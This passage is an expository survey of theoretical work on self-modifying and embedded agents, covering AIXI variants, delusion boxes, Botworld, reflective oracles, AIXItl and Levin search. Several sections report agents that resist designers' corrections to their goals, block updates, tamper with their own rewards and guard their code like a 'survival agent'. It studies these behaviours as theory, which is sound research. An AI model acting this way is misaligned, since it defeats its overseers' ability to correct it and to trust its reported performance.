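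The theorem about realistic agents supports the argument for goal protection, but it adds two conditions. The agent must foresee how a rewrite would affect its later behaviour, and it must judge the result by its present utility function. An ignorant agent fails the first condition, and a hedonistic agent fails the second, however intelligent it is.

Omohundro listed three kinds of system that might want to change their utility functions. One has a utility function that refers to itself, such as "the total time for which my stored utility function is zero". Another saves memory by deleting parts of its utility function that it does not expect to need. The third adds a desire for revenge to make its threats credible. The theorem does not cover these systems because it assumes that neither utility nor the environment depends on what the agent stores internally.

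Protecting a goal can also be bad for other people. If the designers make a mistake in the utility function and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they intend the agent to learn its goal gradually by updating its utility function, it may rewrite itself to stop the updates.

The theorems don't support Omohundro's argument for self-improvement, because in the model, as in AIXI, thinking uses no time or other resources. Everitt and colleagues chose not to make the utility function penalise all rewriting, partly because some rewrites might save computing time, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But saving time has no benefit in their model. Omohundro's argument therefore requires an agent that is not yet optimal, perhaps because its algorithms are slow or it learns badly, while the theorem about goal protection requires an optimal one.

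Both arguments also assume that the agent has a definite goal. Human motivation is messier, and Häggström (2018) examines this as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. Salib (2026) disagrees with Omohundro more directly in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that AI systems are less likely to improve themselves than most accounts assume.

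### Rewards that an agent gives itself

Even a realistic chess agent might tamper with the chess program instead of playing chess, so that it received the reward for a win regardless of what happened on the board. Its utility function would be unchanged, since its utility would still be its latest reward, as the designer specified. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only changes to the agent, not to the percepts it receives.

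Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the environment and the agent, and the agent can program it to change any observation before it arrives. They considered four agents, all variants of AIXI with different utility functions, and argued informally about what each would do.

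The reward-seeking agent programs the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. If $P$ is the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ is the average reward the agent could earn without it, using the box gives an expected reward of at least $P$ per step. Not using it gives at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. If it could earn 0.5 without the box, it would need to be only about 67 per cent sure that the box exists.

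The goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations show that it has achieved some goal, and it prefers to do so sooner, so it uses the box to produce those observations as quickly as it can. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly, so it makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Only this agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations that it wrote itself.

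Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and write each agent's code, which nothing could alter before. At every step, the agent proposes the code it will run next, but the environment determines what code it gets. The code still runs on a computer outside the environment, an arrangement that Orseau and Ring abandoned in later work. For comparison, they also define a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 when its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise.

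They argue that an optimal reward-seeking agent can behave exactly like this survival agent. They consider a simple case where the environment can only leave the agent alone or replace it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. Until it is replaced, the original program can set its reward to 1 at every step. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is how the survival agent defines utility. The two agents therefore score every history the same way, so if they look equally far ahead, they have the same best actions.

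A chess agent of this kind would stop caring about chess and would try to protect its computer. It could do this well because, in the simple case, the box falsifies only the reward, so the agent still sees the real world. The agent would care strongly about its own code, but only about keeping it unchanged.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because they have to replace their view of the world to fool themselves. The goal-seeking agent might first try to make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal in the real world, if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent also needs to keep its program intact, but to watch for threats it has to look at a world it cannot predict perfectly, and each mistake lowers its utility.

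The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it needs to keep choosing intelligently, and the danger to its code makes it more cautious. But survival alone brings it no new knowledge, so it keeps exploring the real environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general AI. This assumes we want a machine whose only aim is to learn, and they do not show that such a machine would be useful or safe for people.

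These arguments are less secure than the theorems about rewriting. The exact match between the reward-seeking agent and the survival agent holds for agents that already know their environment, in a world with only two possible programs. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to come to behave the same way, but they do not prove it.

### When planning is slightly imperfect

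The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect planning. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that even a small departure from it can have large effects. They consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available value by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. If it can rewrite itself, its expected loss of future value, measured from step $t$, can be as large as

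$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss can grow because of discounting. When the agent makes its first choice, a loss at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}$ of its size. The agent might therefore accept a new policy that will fail badly, as long as the failure is far enough in the future.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. From step 67 onwards it is 10, the maximum possible value. For instance, the chess agent could install a program that plays perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing forever. Judged when it was installed, this program would be less than 0.01 worse than perfect play. An agent that could not rewrite itself and came within 0.01 of the best value at every step could never lose this much, because it would have to choose nearly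 as well at step 67 as at step 1.

Whether the later failure matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care that much less about the future, they lose at most 0.01. But if they added discounting only to make planning easier, they may get a machine that works well at first and then fails completely.

Faulty knowledge does not have this effect. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent that plans perfectly, but whose utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the same discount factor, that is 0.2. This limit holds however long the agent runs and whether or not it can rewrite itself. The loss from mistaken beliefs about the environment does not grow either.

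These are worst cases that assume the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that no human corrects it. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect planner would deteriorate like this. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, though its reasoning about those errors could contain errors too.

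## Does an agent that is part of its world need to change its own code?

A real computer is physically part of the world it acts on. Heat can disturb its calculations, engineers can change its program and rivals can read its memory. Theorists call an agent in this position an embedded agent. AIXI is not embedded, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. Other things in the world can respond to an embedded agent's code, so the argument that an optimal agent gains nothing by rewriting itself may fail.

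### Why AIXI's model of the world cannot contain AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable, although all its hypotheses are computable. This mismatch is hard to remove because no program can learn to predict every sequence that programs can print. For any program that predicts bits, someone can write a second program that runs it and, at each step, prints the opposite of the bit it predicts. The first program then gets every bit of that sequence wrong.

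More computing power does not help. If every program had an oracle that answers questions no ordinary program can settle, the hypotheses would become more powerful, but so would the predictor needed to learn them all. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that this gap between the predictor and its hypotheses persists for any deterministic oracle.

AIXI can still consider worlds that contain a computable imitation of itself. But none of its hypotheses explain where its own actions come from, because in its formula the environment program takes those actions as inputs and outputs only percepts.

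Being part of the world matters less than one might expect as long as nothing touches the agent's brain. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says that even a traditional agent can predict that a falling anvil will "kill" it. Its sensors and limbs belong to the environment, so it can foresee that they will break and that no more rewards will arrive. Orseau thinks the traditional picture is safe if the skull never breaks, the brain never ages, and drugs, heat and magnetic fields can't affect it. Without these guarantees, the agent may not keep computing as it assumes it will. He adds that source code is even easier to tamper with than a human brain.

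### A trade that depends on source code

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, designed a game that AIXI loses because it can't change its code. The game lasts five steps and takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots carry their own computers. One robot, Rob, starts in the left square with cargo worth $1. Another, Omega, starts in the right square with cargo worth $100 and shields that Rob can't break in time. Rob's score is the total value of what robots in the left square hold at the end.

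Omega is willing to drop its cargo at the third step if Rob drops its own at the same time. But Omega wants to be sure beforehand that Rob will do so. Rob's program is too large for Omega to simulate, so Omega inspects the first eight registers, or memory slots, of Rob's computer. These must hold a tiny program that will obviously drop the cargo on the next turn and do nothing else during that turn. Afterwards, the program may hand control to any code stored elsewhere in Rob's memory. Omega accepts that this test will reject some honest robots, because it cares only about never trusting a dishonest one.

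To win, Rob must move right, load the tiny program, drop its cargo, pick up Omega's and carry it home. Soares wrote a short program that does this but can do nothing else.

AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI, cannot change its own code. The code sits in Rob's program register, and AIXItl acts by writing commands in a separate output register, which never alter the code. Omega therefore finds AIXItl in the registers where the tiny program should be, and keeps its cargo. Soares lets Rob play the game repeatedly with its memory intact, so it has time to learn the rules, but no amount of learning helps. Even the full AIXI would fail in a version of Botworld that could run it.

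The game undermines the step in the no-gain argument that treats a rewrite as just another policy. That step is correct when rewards depend only on what an agent does, but Omega's decision depends on the contents of Rob's memory. Two robots could have the same policy, both willing to drop their cargo at the third step, and only the one with the right registers would get the $100.

Soares concluded that agents may need to modify themselves for reasons other than becoming smarter. Rob's rewrite is a self-improvement in the broad sense that it raises expected reward, but it doesn't make Rob better at predicting or planning. AIXI's intelligence doesn't protect it from this kind of problem.

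Soares also described a game in which nobody reads any code. Rob can cooperate with Omega, or exploit it after a long calculation. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega can detect the heat from a long calculation and defects when it does, so Rob does best to cooperate without calculating and get 2 points. But AIXItl in Rob's place would get only 1, because it runs through a vast number of programs before every action and so always gives off heat.

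Soares describes a similar game, in which a box of prizes destroys itself if its thermometer detects a hot agent. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, finds this game unconvincing. Wyeth argues that an approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware runs would learn that some calculations lead to bad results, just as it learns the effects of its other actions. If it has no such control, the game is unfair. This seems right about heat, which an agent could learn to manage through a suitable output. It also shows that the outcome of both games depends on which parts of itself an agent can control.

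### Replies to Soares

Several people who discussed the Botworld game blamed Rob's wiring. A robot whose wiring could not carry the command "move right" would fail at many tasks, however intelligent its program was. People can't rewrite their brains at will either. And if AIXItl were outside Botworld and designed a program for Rob, it could design a winning one.

Soares agreed with the last point and said it was the one he had been making. AIXItl does well from outside the world but badly from inside it, where any agent that people build will be. Connecting AIXItl's output to Rob's program register would not solve the problem, because Rob would run AIXItl for only one step. After that, Rob would run whatever AIXItl had written, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. An untrained agent would probably overwrite itself with something useless.

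A more careful repair keeps AIXItl in a backup. At each turn, the robot runs AIXItl, treats its output as a program, runs that program to the end and then restores AIXItl. Rob could then show Omega the registers Omega wants to see. To AIXItl, each program is an action, so whether the robot modifies itself depends on whether the temporary program counts as code or as output. But the backup is still part of the world, and AIXItl assumes that it will always choose the next action, so it does not account for the fact that it could lose the backup and with it all its later choices.

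Others replied that AIXI can learn about changes to its code. Some of its hypotheses describe worlds that respond to its actions until a certain moment and then to those of another program, its successor. If AIXI came to believe such a hypothesis, it could work out which successor would bring the most reward and act to create that successor.

This reply has two difficulties. Every successor in these hypotheses is computable and AIXI isn't, so AIXI can't represent the case where it continues unchanged inside the world. It also has to choose its first rewrite before seeing what a rewrite does. Until then, a world that will switch to a successor may produce the same percepts as one that won't, and the switch takes extra bits to describe, so the universal prior gives more weight to the world without it. Learning by trial is dangerous because a bad rewrite may be permanent. A defender of the reply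 suggested giving the agent built-in caution, or a guardian to protect it until it has learned enough.

Omega offers the same trade to any robot that can arrange its registers, so it doesn't single out AIXItl. That matters because losing a game designed against one agent need not be a serious fault. Orseau and Ring point out that an environment that can read an agent's code can give that agent no reward and every other agent the maximum. No agent can then do as well as all others in every environment.

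Soares's central claim therefore holds: rewards can depend on an agent's code, and an agent that can't control its code will miss some of them. The critics are right that better wiring could solve this particular game, and that AIXI could learn something about its successors. But each of these fixes produces an agent with a different relation to the world, and the proofs of AIXI's optimality don't show how well that agent would do.

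### Choosing the first bits of memory

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the separation between agent and world in two stages. A "space-embedded" agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can change both, but a computer with unlimited resources outside the environment still runs the code. Such an agent could in principle predict that engineers will upgrade it, which AIXI and AIXItl cannot do. For a "space-time-embedded" agent, the environment also runs the code, so the agent gets only as much memory and computing time as the world provides.

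At this second stage, an agent is just a pattern of bits inside a larger computation. The question becomes which bits to start with:

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the initial pattern, at most $l$ bits long, and $\pi_t$ is what the agent's part of the world contains at step $t$. The function $\rho$ gives the probability of each new pattern given the earlier ones, $u$ is the utility of the sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$.

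AIXI's formula takes a maximum over every future action, while the formula for an embedded agent takes a single maximum, over the agent's initial bits. Once those bits are set, the world's laws determine everything that follows. Only the programmers who write the bits really choose anything, and they are part of the world too. The limit $l$ is the largest number of bits they are prepared to write. It applies only at the start, so the agent can grow later.

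Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and it gets a utility of 1 at each step while the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the initial square whose heart is expected to survive longest. If the square is large enough, it might contain machinery that detects gliders and responds to them, and the heart might move out of its original cells.

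The equation allows an agent to rewrite itself but doesn't require it. Whether the optimal agent is self-modifying depends on $\rho$, the laws and contents of the world. The best initial square might rebuild its own machinery when gliders get through, or it might be a solid barrier that never changes. Orseau and Ring treat reasoning about oneself in the same way, saying that the best agent will do as much of it as is useful in its environment.

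Some people worried that the framework was too general because it no longer requires inputs and outputs, which many consider essential to an agent. In the MIRI interview, Orseau accepted that it can even describe a stone. But he said that real agents have no clear boundary either, because a program might copy itself and spread its parts over many computers and robots. Others thought the framework was too difficult to use. He replied that the aim was to get closer to reality, not to make theorems easy.

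Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. The equation states the programmers' problem accurately but offers almost no guidance on solving it, because everything specific is contained in $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring themselves say that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$. AIXI's formula at least describes how an agent should learn and plan.

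Later work has tried to add structure. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent, but it describes the agent's capabilities in terms of its inputs and outputs. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced Benja Fallenstein and Soares's study of agents that see their own future versions as ordinary parts of the world. In one model based on formal logic, a naive agent of this kind could put off an important task forever.

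### When an agent cannot trust its memory

If an agent's memory is part of the world, the environment can alter it. In the companion paper *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that its memory was false. To isolate the problem, they let the environment alter the agent's memory of its history but not its code.

The agent can catch some forgeries, because any memory of an action it would never have taken must be false. But an environment can easily avoid recording such an action. For example, it could let the agent act normally for 100 steps, delete the last 50 from its memory, change the final observation that remains, and repeat. Every action in memory is still one the agent would have taken after the observations recorded before it, so the history looks genuine however often the environment alters it.

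A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment could still deceive a reward-seeking agent infinitely often. In some environments such an agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable. The environment can then give it an entire false past of the right length, containing the actions it would have taken. An agent that seeks only knowledge is harder to deceive in this way because its actions remain unpredictable.

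They also proved that an agent with an alterable memory may have to act at random. Consider an environment with two actions, left and right. After each of the first two steps, the environment gives no reward and resets the agent's memory to the same state, "blank". The second step is therefore the first time the agent acts with a blank memory. From the third step on, the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its action differs from the one it took at the second step. Otherwise it gets no reward and its memory is reset to blank.

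A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its memory is blank. If it went left the first time, it goes left again, gets no reward and has its memory blanked again, so its average reward is 0. An agent that tosses a coin at every step differs from its earlier choice half the time, so its average approaches one half. AIXI is deterministic, so its intelligence would not help it here.

This example also shows another use for self-modification. The theorem assumes that the code stays fixed. If the agent could rewrite its code and the environment did not alter it, the agent could go left when it found its memory blank and change its program to go right from then on. It would earn 1 at every step from the third onwards, which is better than tossing a coin. The new code would record something that the agent could not keep in its memory, but it would be no cleverer than the old code.

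### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Space-time embedding gives up AIXI's way of learning and planning. Another approach keeps both but enlarges the set of hypotheses to include the agent itself. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano made this possible with a device called a reflective oracle.

An ordinary oracle answers questions about ordinary programs. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. As Kusum defines it, a question consists of a history, a threshold $p$ and a program that may use random numbers. The oracle answers yes if the program, given that history, will output 1 with a probability above $p$, and no if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. If the program might run forever without any output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1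 in a consistent way.

The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

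*Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that reflective oracles allow one to reason about agents in the same way as about other parts of the environment. Suppose two agents each place a coin on a table. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. To choose well, each must predict the other, who is predicting the first. With ordinary programs, this chain of predictions could go on forever. With a reflective oracle, each agent can ask whether heads is worth more to it than tails by turning the comparison into a question about a program's output. The consistent solution is for both agents to be indifferent and to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

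Researchers at MIRI used a reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. Reflective AIXI is itself such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it and other agents of equal power. The agent gives some probability to the world it is really in, a condition theorists call a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that under this condition an agent's predictions converge to the truth even when the world contains other learning agents.

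That framework goes further by having agents predict whole universes, including their own actions, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program must each decide whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent that knows it faces a copy can expect the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Unlike Rob, it doesn't need to change its code to reach a good agreement. But this works because the agents are alike, whereas Omega is a simple machine that judges Rob by its registers.

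No program can correctly answer every question put to a reflective oracle, but some of these oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program's guesses at their answers eventually settle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that such an oracle exists for programs with any finite set of outputs. An agent built on it has an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point for a provisional answer or run for longer to get a better one. Exact AIXI has no such algorithm, since it is not limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter therefore think that reflective AIXI both deals with embeddedness and suggests a way to approximate AIXI. In practice, a good answer could still take impossibly long to compute.

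### Predicting one's own actions without an oracle

Wyeth and Hutter also tested a simpler idea, "joint AIXI", which applies the universal prior to actions as well as percepts, as if a single program produced both. It predicts each percept from all the actions and percepts before it.

Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose that two programs are equally likely given the history so far, but the first gave the agent's next action a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1. After taking that action, joint AIXI considers the first program nine times as likely as the second and relies more on its predictions about the environment. AIXI would leave their relative weights unchanged, because it takes its actions as given and does not try to predict them.

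Theorists had generally assumed that this simple approach would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter showed that it can. They considered one of the simplest possible environments, which returns a reward of 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this rule. The probability it gives to the correct reward keeps dropping back below some fixed level less than 1. The proof adapts an earlier result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who constructed such a sequence using the predictor's own forecasts to choose the unpredictable bits. AIXI itself learns the rule whatever actions it takes, because it has a hypothesis about rewards alone.

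Under the universal prior, the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Rescaling them to add up to exactly 1 lets joint AIXI learn to predict every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question.

The negative result is limited because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever pick a sequence like the adversary's, or whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. Neither theorem shows what Joint AIXI would do if it could change its code.

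Kusum showed in August 2026 that reflective oracles remove this problem for prediction. Suppose every second bit of a sequence copies the one before, and nothing is known about the other bits. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that follows the copying rule where it applies and otherwise uses the predictor's own forecasts. This hypothesis is in the predictor's class because the predictor itself is. The predictor's total performance can therefore be worse than the hypothesis's by only a limited amount, so it must eventually learn the rule. The same argument works for computable rules that specify only probabilities. This answers the question about chance for the reflective predictor but not for the ordinary one, and it applies to agents only insofar as they need to predict.

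### A robot that expects to malfunction

In July 2025, Wyeth proposed self-reflective AIXI, an agent that combines these ideas. It uses a reflective oracle to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Like Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that also predicts its own behaviour, it plans only one step ahead, choosing the action with the highest expected reward given its prediction of what it will do afterwards.

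Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room is worth 1, but half the time the robot breaks a pipe instead, which is worth −3. AIXI plans each visit as if it will choose its own actions once inside, so it values going in at 1 and keeps returning. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it often breaks pipes there, so it values going in at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 and stays outside.

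An agent needs this sort of foresight to judge changes to its own code, whether they come from radiation, an engineer or the agent itself. The 2016 theorems on goal preservation apply only to agents that foresee how a rewrite will change their behaviour. Wyeth leaves open what would happen if self-reflective AIXI read its own source code and became almost certain of its next action. It would then have to estimate the results of actions it was nearly sure it would not take.

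Self-prediction also has a drawback. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in because it assumes that it will then make the best choice. Self-reflective AIXI stays put if it gives sinking a probability above one half, so it never discovers that it would have swum. Wyeth sees a trade-off, because an agent that always trusts its future choices cannot allow for the possibility that something will corrupt them.

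Wyeth tried to prove that an agent acts almost optimally if it is almost certain it will keep following its own rule. He has since added a note that the proof is broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take. A special kind of reflective oracle might repair the proof, but he does not think the theorem is true as stated. *AIXI Agent foundations*, the series of posts that includes this proposal, still holds that many of the failures people attribute to AIXI can be overcome within the theory or will not arise in practice.

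Wyeth makes an exception for limited computing power. An agent with AIXI's resources would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so he no longer expects the theory to explain directly how a limited agent should use either. Wyeth and Hutter call the same gap the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, which can represent a world that contains itself but still has unlimited time to think. They say it is unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

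## Does limited computing time make self-improvement necessary?

The ideal agents described so far can compute for an unlimited time before they act. A real program has limited time, so even a change that only makes it faster may be worthwhile.

AIXI ignores this kind of gain. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common cipher. Anyone who can find the two prime factors of a large published number can decrypt the message. A very short program can find them, so AIXI has almost nothing to learn and decrypts the message easily. On a real computer, the same program could take longer than anyone could wait.

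### When a rewrite pays for itself

Suppose a program needs 10 seconds for each task, but could spend 2,000 seconds rewriting itself to cut that to 5. It would make up the time spent rewriting after 400 tasks. With 1,000 tasks ahead, it would finish in 7,000 seconds instead of 10,000. If it had only 300 tasks, rewriting itself would make it finish 500 seconds later.

If a second rewrite took as long as the first and halved the time per task again, it would save only 2.5 seconds a task and take 800 tasks to make up the time spent on it. Over 1,000 tasks, it would save another 500 seconds after subtracting that time. A third rewrite would need 1,600 tasks, so a program with 1,000 tasks to do should stop after two, even though it could still get faster.

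The example assumes that the program already has the rewrite and that the gain from it is known. Finding a faster method also takes time, and if the search took more than 3,000 seconds, the first rewrite would no longer be worthwhile.

Limited time can therefore give a program a reason to improve. But its code doesn't necessarily have to change, because one fixed program could contain many methods and learn which to use. Several theorists have taken this idea to its limit, with fixed programs that search through all possible methods.

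### AIXItl

Hutter designed AIXItl to do at least as well as any agent program that is at most $l$ bits long and spends at most $t$ steps on each action. His 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* outlined a time-limited agent, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl in full.

A more obvious design would keep AIXI's method of planning but consider only environments that a short, fast program can simulate. Hutter rejected it because the agent would still plan by brute force, following every possible future. It would outperform other brute-force planners, but chess programs that plan this way play very badly when limited to a reasonable time. AIXItl instead searches through complete agents, which can plan by any method.

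In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of how much reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A useless program could be selected every time by outputting a very high estimate, so AIXItl admits only programs whose estimates provably never exceed the program's value, meaning its expected future reward under the universal prior.

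The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of a chosen length $l_P$ and check whether it is a proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs for which there is a proof.
2. Discard any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history. If a program has not answered after $t$ steps, stop it and count its claim as 0.
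4. Take the action with the highest claim, receive the next percept and return to step 3.

Hutter proved that no program within these limits ever makes a higher claim than the one AIXItl follows. But the program with the highest claim may not choose the best action. Suppose one program recommends turning left, with a claimed value of 0.6 and a true value of 0.7, while another recommends turning right, with a claimed value of 0.3 and a true value of 0.9. AIXItl turns left, even though turning right is worth more. It is sure to match only those programs that can justify their actions with high claims. Hutter doubts that programs above a certain complexity can find good actions without some sort of justification, but he accepts that this justification may be hard to turn into a provable number.

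AIXItl can also follow a different program in every cycle, so each program must be able to continue what another began. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, which is usually harder than taking over between games.

The main difficulty is the computing time, which is of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. For $l = 100$, which limits programs to only 100 bits, or roughly a dozen characters of text, AIXItl may have to run about $10^{30}$ programs before each action. A computer that completed 10 trillion runs every second would need about 4 billion years.

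The set-up takes even longer. A proof about a program is usually much longer than the program itself, and the number of strings to check doubles with every extra bit. For proofs of 1,000 bits, there are about $10^{301}$ strings. Looking back in 2012, Hutter called AIXItl provably optimal but still computationally intractable. (Practical approximations of AIXI use other methods.)

The candidate programs can store results and reuse them in later cycles, but AIXItl keeps running all of them, even if the same one has made the best claim a million times in a row.

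### Levin search

AIXItl builds on a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check. For instance, factoring a large number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying.

Levin search runs all programs in parallel and checks their outputs until one produces a correct answer. A program of $\ell$ bits gets a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time. If that program would find and verify the answer in time $T$ on its own, Levin search takes at most $2^{\ell}\cdot T$.

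If a 20-bit program would solve a problem in one second, Levin search may need up to about a million seconds, or 12 days. If the shortest program that works in one second has 40 bits, the limit rises to about 35,000 years. But this slowdown depends only on the program, not on the size of the problem. If some program can factor very large numbers quickly, Levin search can factor them too, slower by the same multiple for all of them, and nobody has to know which program it is.

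### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced this huge factor with 5. His algorithm, $M$, starts with a precise description of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it. Let $p$ be any program that provably solves the same problem, and let $t_p(x)$ be a proven limit on its running time for input $x$. Then

$$\text{time}_M(x)\;\le\;5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

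Here $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the limit $t_p(x)$, and is often very short. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on the input.

$M$ runs three routines at once. The first gets 10 per cent of the computing time and writes out all possible proofs in order of length. When it finds a proof that some program solves the problem within some time limit, it adds both to a list. The second routine also gets 10 per cent and computes each listed limit for the current input.

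The third routine gets the remaining 80 per cent and runs the program with the lowest time limit found so far. It runs the program for 1 step, then starts again and runs it for 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, switching to a better program whenever one turns up. Because of the restarts, it may take up to four times as many steps as the program's time limit. Since it gets only 80 per cent of the computing time, the factor of 4 becomes 5.

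Matrix multiplication shows how strong the result is. The standard way to multiply two $n\times n$ tables of numbers takes about $2n^3$ steps. Volker Strassen found a method whose time grows only as $n^{2.81}$, and Hutter considered that a method might exist whose time grows as $n^2\log n$. If it exists and has the necessary proofs, $M$ is already at most about five times slower than that method for large enough tables, even though nobody has discovered it.

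Hutter also proved that a problem's fastest program, up to the same factor and constants, is among the shortest that provably solve it. This is because $M$ adds only a fixed amount of code to the description of the problem. If that description is as short as possible, the combined program is nearly as short and has $M$'s speed. Becoming faster in this sense therefore does not require an ever more complicated program.

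The algorithm applies only to "well-defined" problems. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that these problems have both formal proofs that solutions are correct and running-time limits that a program can provably calculate quickly. Hutter says his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

### Why the constants defeat these methods

In theoretical computer science, a constant is a quantity that doesn't grow with the size of the input. Constants matter less as inputs get larger, and theorists often leave them out. But Hutter's $c_p$ contains the factor $2^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the proof about $p$. A proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, makes $c_p$ larger than $10^{300}$ steps.

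If $M$ has many inputs to solve, it can save the progress of its proof search and complete the search only once. The search is then like the 2,000-second rewrite, but takes far longer. If the faster program saved a billion steps on every task, $M$ would have to solve more than $10^{291}$ tasks to save as many steps as the search took.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, Schmidhuber used the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a number of cities. If some method provably takes about $n^5$ steps for $n$ cities, Hutter's algorithm also takes about $n^5$ steps, plus a constant for the proof search. The constant hardly matters when a problem is large enough, and almost all problems are, since there are infinitely many larger ones. But the problems people want to solve are small by comparison. For these, Schmidhuber said,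 he and his colleagues used neural networks and simple search methods, which have no such proof of optimality but are much more practical.

Hutter noted that Levin search had solved some difficult learning problems when researchers used it with care, despite a similarly large constant. He hoped his algorithm could become similarly useful if better theorem provers replaced its exhaustive search for proofs. He also asked whether searching for asymptotically fastest programs would typically produce ones that are slow on inputs of practical size. His own examples suggested that it would, though he thought this might only reflect "our inability to do better".

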